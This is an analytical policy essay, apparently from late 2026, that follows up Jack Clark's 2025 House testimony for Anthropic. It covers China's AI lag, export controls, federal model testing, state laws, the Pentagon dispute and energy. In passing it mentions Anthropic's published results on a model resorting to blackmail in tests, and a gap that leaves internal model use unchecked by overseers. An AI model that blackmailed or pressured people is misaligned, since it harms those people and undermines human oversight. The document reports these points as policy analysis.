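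Clark and Beall had already given Darin LaHood a stronger answer. Beall argued that loose rules for nuclear power had led to an accident, which brought so much regulation that America lost much of the industry. Clark agreed that an AI accident could have the same effect. On this view, some caution now would help America avoid a slowdown later. Beall added that only relative speed matters in a race, so America could be careful without losing its lead if it also slowed China down. This makes safety depend partly on export controls, which Clark also wanted.

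Mowshowitz, who wrote the most detailed response to the testimony, thought Clark was right about the trade-off for the time being. He considered safer models more useful and Anthropic's focus on security a strategic advantage, but he expected much harder trade-offs later.

### Mowshowitz's criticism of Clark

Mowshowitz mainly objected to what Clark left out. He accused Anthropic of knowing that the situation was worse than the public realised and hiding this because it thought that was good strategy. He was especially frustrated that Clark told Khanna it was too early to decide whether testing should be mandatory, because Mowshowitz thought the answer should have been yes. He also noted that Clark answered questions about jobs by recommending better data, even though Amodei had publicly predicted that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar work within five years.

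"Hides" is too strong, because Anthropic had published the blackmail results, Amodei had made his jobs prediction in public, and Clark brought up the blackmail himself in his opening statement. He held back a judgement about how bad things could get. Beall told the same committee that people might lose control of very advanced AI, so a witness could say such things without alienating its members. But Beall had no company to defend against Ashley Hinson's questions about conflicts of interest.

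Mowshowitz also had two objections to the race itself. He argued that if China is a fast follower, as Mahnken said, speeding up whenever it catches up achieves little, because China will follow at the new pace too. He also thought that if the race is to superintelligence, everyone loses by default, even if America gets there first. Clark partly conceded the second objection when he said "not sufficient," but he didn't really answer the first.

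Seth Moulton accepted that America had to win but did not think winning was enough. He also wanted an international agreement, something like the Geneva Conventions, to limit adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken told him the world was very far from such an agreement. In his September answers to Moulton, Clark wrote that export controls would preserve America's "bargaining position in establishing international norms". This is the clearest use he gave for an American lead, and it suggests he saw winning as a way to set terms for other countries, including China.

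### How far behind China is in December 2026

A lead is useful for bargaining or preparing defences only if it lasts long enough. Clark wrote in September 2025 that R1 had "temporarily" cut America's lead from 18 months to 6. Since then, most estimates have put the lead at two to eight months, depending on who measures it and how.

In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which British and American government testers published a week after K3's release, found K3 far behind at hacking, which undercuts the headline. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while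 the leading models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

The best recent overall figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He takes a model's score on a combined index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

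Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

| Chinese model | Who estimated the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | Anthropic | About 6 months |
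| R1 (January 2025) | Raschka | 130 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own data | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Raschka | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3, hacking only (October 2026) | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (December 2026) | Raschka | 93 days |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of test matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its own benchmarks in advance, including some that no developer could have seen, and V4 did much worse on several of them. On one private software test it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark made the same point in 2025, when public tests made the updated R1 look closer to the frontier than Anthropic's private ones did. Raschka's three-month estimate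 could be too low for the same reason. He also compares only public models, and American labs may have better ones that they haven't released.

Clark was therefore right that America leads, and it has kept its lead for 18 months, but the lead is small. If an American company built powerful AI in early 2027 and the lag stayed between three and eight months, a Chinese company would have it before the end of that year, quite possibly with open weights. America could pull further ahead if AI speeds up research at its leading labs more than in China. But American progress could also help Chinese companies keep closing the gap, if they learn from American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training on its outputs.

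### Chinese safeguards

Because the lead is short, it matters more whether Chinese developers add their own safeguards. In June 2025, Clark said the main intervention Anthropic could see in DeepSeek's models was political. A year later, this still looked roughly right for hacking, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American testers asked it to.

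In October, Moonshot changed course and announced that it had deliberately limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). It limited the model before releasing the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Maier called the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits "frank" and unusual for a product launch.

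That is a good safeguard for an open-weight model. Users can run downloaded weights without the company's filters, so it helps to weaken the dangerous ability itself before release. A Chinese company also gave up some capability for safety, a tradeoff Mahnken had doubted anyone in China was even discussing.

But Moonshot itself measured the reduction, and Maier noted that outsiders could not check its launch figures until the weights came out. The change also concerned hacking, while Clark worried mainly about biology. His claim that Chinese developers intervene only for political reasons is no longer true of Moonshot. The evidence still fits a weaker claim, that their safeguards lag behind American ones. Any shortfall in an open-weight release is permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

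## What Clark asked the government to do and what followed

### Export controls

Clark first asked for stronger export controls, to make it harder for China to build powerful models. He told Krishnamoorthi that the competition with China "fundamentally runs on compute", and that selling China advanced chips would give it the tools to build powerful AI. When Ritchie Torres asked how close China was to matching the foreign companies that make the best chips and chipmaking machines, Clark said China was multiple years behind.

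Mahnken supported export controls but told the House Select Committee on China that they would not be enough. He said controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and few people had the know-how. The best chips are similar in that only a few companies can make them, but unlike enriched uranium, they can be rented over the internet. A Chinese company can, for example, rent chips in a Malaysian data centre. Beall urged Congress to close this loophole. Clark said cloud companies needed enough security to avoid "accidentally selling compute to our rivals".

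At the time of the hearing, US policy was close to what Clark wanted. In April 2025 the administration had stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. It reversed this decision three months later, as Becher explained in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In his September answers, Clark objected that the H20 would give China fast memory that it couldn't otherwise buy. Inference, or running a trained model, depends heavily on memory. He cited an advocacy group's estimate that the H20 was 20% better at inference than the H100, which the government had banned from sale to China, and about twice as good as Huawei's Ascend 910C. When Torres raised the memory problem at the hearing, Clark had replied only that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

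Nvidia and the administration thought America would lose more by refusing to sell chips to China than by selling them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in July 2025 that sales would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

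Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, took up the word "addiction" in a Senate hearing that December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he said the only addiction Beijing would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He also asked the administration not to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Trump approved the sales the same month, on terms that let the government collect a 25% tariff.

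Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to speed up approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" so far, AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

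Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing began admitting H200s in August, one licence at a time, and that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips.

That supports Chhabra's reply to Lutnick, because China's government mostly turned down the chips that were supposed to make it dependent. It also means Clark's fear of large-scale sales was slow to come true. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. But on 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

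The day before, the administration had moved against the rental loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

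Beall had asked for a similar rule 17 months earlier, but this one followed a scandal over the same loophole. Huang had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

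Rented chips may have mattered much more than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Licensed sales to China would have brought in about $10 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. The comparison is rough, since the rule may also affect business unrelated to China.

Clark had asked for controls on "certain model weights" as well as chips, but he never told the committee which weights. At the hearing, Beall pointed out that chip controls do less good if American companies publish powerful models that China can download. Haley Stevens later asked Clark whether Congress should consider licensing open models that pose national security risks. He replied that the government should be able to test them, but he did not address licensing.

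### Whether the controls slowed China

Clark's best evidence was DeepSeek's trouble with its next model. He wrote in September 2025 that the company had delayed the model's release after failing to train it on Huawei chips. In the week of the hearing, Transformer noted that Chinese cloud companies also expected a shortage of H20s to slow the model's adoption.

He also cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, but described Liang's complaint in two ways. In one answer, he said Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power to match American ones. In another, he said DeepSeek was at a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. The first would mean that Chinese labs use chips less efficiently. Only the second, which would mean that they have fewer good chips, would be clear evidence for the controls.

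R1 is weak evidence either way, because DeepSeek reported training R1's underlying model on H800s, Nvidia chips it had probably bought before the controls covered them in October 2023.

Chhabra argued that China was short of compute. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. But Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned from export to China. The outlet did not explain what the signs were. An export lawyer suggested that the training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

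The controls have probably delayed Chinese companies and raised their costs without stopping them from getting the best chips. It's much harder to estimate the delay. Chhabra rightly asked where America would be without the controls, but he did not offer an estimate. China's short lag doesn't reveal the size of the delay, because nobody knows how short the lag would have been if China could buy chips freely.

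### Federal testing

Second, Clark asked for more federal capacity to test models. Anthropic's voluntary agreement with CAISI left the company free to decide when to release a model, whatever the testers found. Clark told Ro Khanna that such agreements covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with some kinds of cyberattack.

Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses needed mandatory outside checks, even if the checker only verified that a company met its own standards. Clark thought this was "too early", because industry and government first had to agree on the tests. He hoped they would do so within a year, before powerful AI arrived. That order was reasonable, but it left no fallback if the tests were late. Khanna's minimal version also didn't need a national standard, since the checker would only hold a company to its own.

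Clark was also cautious about funding. When Jill Tokuda told him that NIST had faced a cut of up to 20% of its staff and asked whether he was worried, he praised NIST's work but did not say that Congress should reject the cuts. He was more direct in September, when he asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently, pay for staff who understood both AI and national security, and give testers more access to classified computing.

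For about a year, CAISI did useful work on an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It was still publishing evaluations of Chinese models in July 2026.

CAISI's director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. In November it still had no permanent head, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

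Some people thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics worried that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Without published reports, outsiders can't easily tell which has happened.

Meanwhile, in June 2026, Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to those with advanced hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the order was a mistake that prepared the way for a licensing regime, and called the decision to classify the details "egregious".

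The administration finished the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was for testing AI models' ability to hack, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

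The year Clark had allowed passed without public, agreed tests for the dangers he had listed. Officials and companies may have agreed on hacking tests in private, but those would not cover biology, the danger he had stressed most.

The voluntary system also had a gap around companies' internal use of their models. The analyst Dave Kasten pointed out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it. A check before public release would miss any danger during that month, and automated AI research would begin with internal use.

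In June 2026 OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, went further than Clark had by calling for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models under a mandatory process. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would not have the power to block their release.

### State and federal transparency laws

Clark told Darin LaHood that "there must be a Federal solution", based on transparency and better security at AI companies. He told Seth Moulton that if Congress did not act, the country should keep the option of acting at the state level. He was therefore against the moratorium in practice, though he never said so outright at the hearing.

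After the Senate removed the moratorium, states acted before the federal government did. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act. By June 2026 Illinois legislators had passed a bill that went further by requiring outside audits of whether companies follow their own plans. That requirement is close to the minimal check that Khanna had proposed.

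In December 2025 Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a lasting override still needed legislation.

The most serious attempt came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a 269-page draft that would:

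- authorise CAISI permanently, with $100 million a year
- set federal transparency rules similar to California's and New York's
- require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were good enough
- block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while still allowing laws on how people use them.

The draft covered most of what Clark had asked for, and its audits went beyond his requests. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer called it the "most serious AI safety bill yet", although it did not require companies to follow an auditor's advice. An aide to Trahan told him that the final bill would require this.

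AI safety groups disagreed about whether the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Supporters thought the country urgently needed federal institutions and might not get a better offer. Americans for Responsible Innovation was among the opponents. One common worry was that the draft could override some state child-safety laws without replacing them. Clark's 2025 position fits better with the supporters, since he wanted state action mainly as a substitute for a federal law.

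Hashim expected the bill to stall, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical too. In November CAISI was still operating on $10 million.

### Government use and the Pentagon dispute

Clark's third request was for the government to use more AI. In his written testimony, he blamed slow purchasing for holding this back. Agencies had to get each new version of a model approved separately, and buying through intermediaries could add 4 to 24 months. He wanted approval for whole families of models, direct contracts with AI companies and, eventually, an AI assistant for every federal worker.

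Anthropic had already adapted Claude for intelligence work. Its Claude Gov models refused fewer requests involving classified material than ordinary Claude did. But in September Clark told Moulton that people should stay involved in high-risk decisions and that Anthropic banned some uses entirely.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Clark had warned Congress about delays in getting AI into government, but not about what would happen if the government and a supplier disagreed over how the AI could be used.

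The break was never complete. By June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking, possibly with help from Anthropic staff working inside the agency. Transformer took this as a sign that the fight was easing, but later that month Reason still asked Clark about a "government clampdown" on Anthropic and the company's red lines on surveillance and weapons.

### Energy

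Clark told Torres that the 50 gigawatts of new capacity Anthropic wanted by 2027 were for the AI industry. By Torres's figures, the entire United States had added just over 50 gigawatts in 2024, while China had added more than 400. Chhabra later put China's lead at more than ten to one, probably because he subtracted the plants that the United States had closed.

At the 2024 rate, America would pass 50 gigawatts of new capacity long before the end of 2027. That would not meet Anthropic's target, because homes, factories and other businesses would use much of the power. American grids also have little spare capacity. Chhabra said they typically keep about 15% more than they need, compared with 80–100% in China.

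Clark ranked power first among the country's needs, but he avoided the most important energy question before Congress that week. Torres told him that the budget bill would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy, and cited an analysis which found that this endangered about 156 gigawatts of planned projects. That is three times what Anthropic said AI needed. Clark replied that the country should look at all options and that he could not comment on individual power sources.

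Local opposition has since become another obstacle. By June 2026 New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on data centres, and Illinois's governor had suspended their tax breaks. Only 26% of Americans supported building data centres for AI, the lowest share among 15 large economies.

### Whether the requests served Anthropic

Anthropic's commercial interests deserved more attention than the political ties Ashley Hinson had asked about. Export controls hold back the company's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. Those chips were valuable to Anthropic because, as Clark told Krishnamoorthi, every frontier AI company had underestimated how much compute it would need. Direct contracts would make it easier to sell Claude to the government, and new power plants would help supply Anthropic's data centres.

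In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made a harsher charge, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into passing rules that would hurt smaller companies. He was responding to a new essay in which Clark argued that some fear of AI was appropriate, not to the June testimony.

Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on much of AI policy. He also pointed out that California's law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

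Sacks's charge does not fit the testimony well. A company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would have welcomed mandatory testing, because large firms can afford it more easily. Khanna gave Clark the chance to ask for mandatory testing, and Clark declined. Most of his requests would have cost American start-ups little, and a voluntary testing system would have cost them nothing.

Anthropic has also taken positions that cost it business. In September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models, and later risked its government contracts over surveillance and weapons. These choices may have helped its reputation, but they are hard to explain as a plan to capture regulators.

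The simpler criticism is that Clark asked very little of Anthropic. He wanted the government to restrict China, fund testing, buy more AI and help provide power. The transparency rules he favoured would mostly have required Anthropic to keep publishing what it already published. Mandatory checks would have been the most demanding requirement for his company, and he wanted to delay the decision on them.
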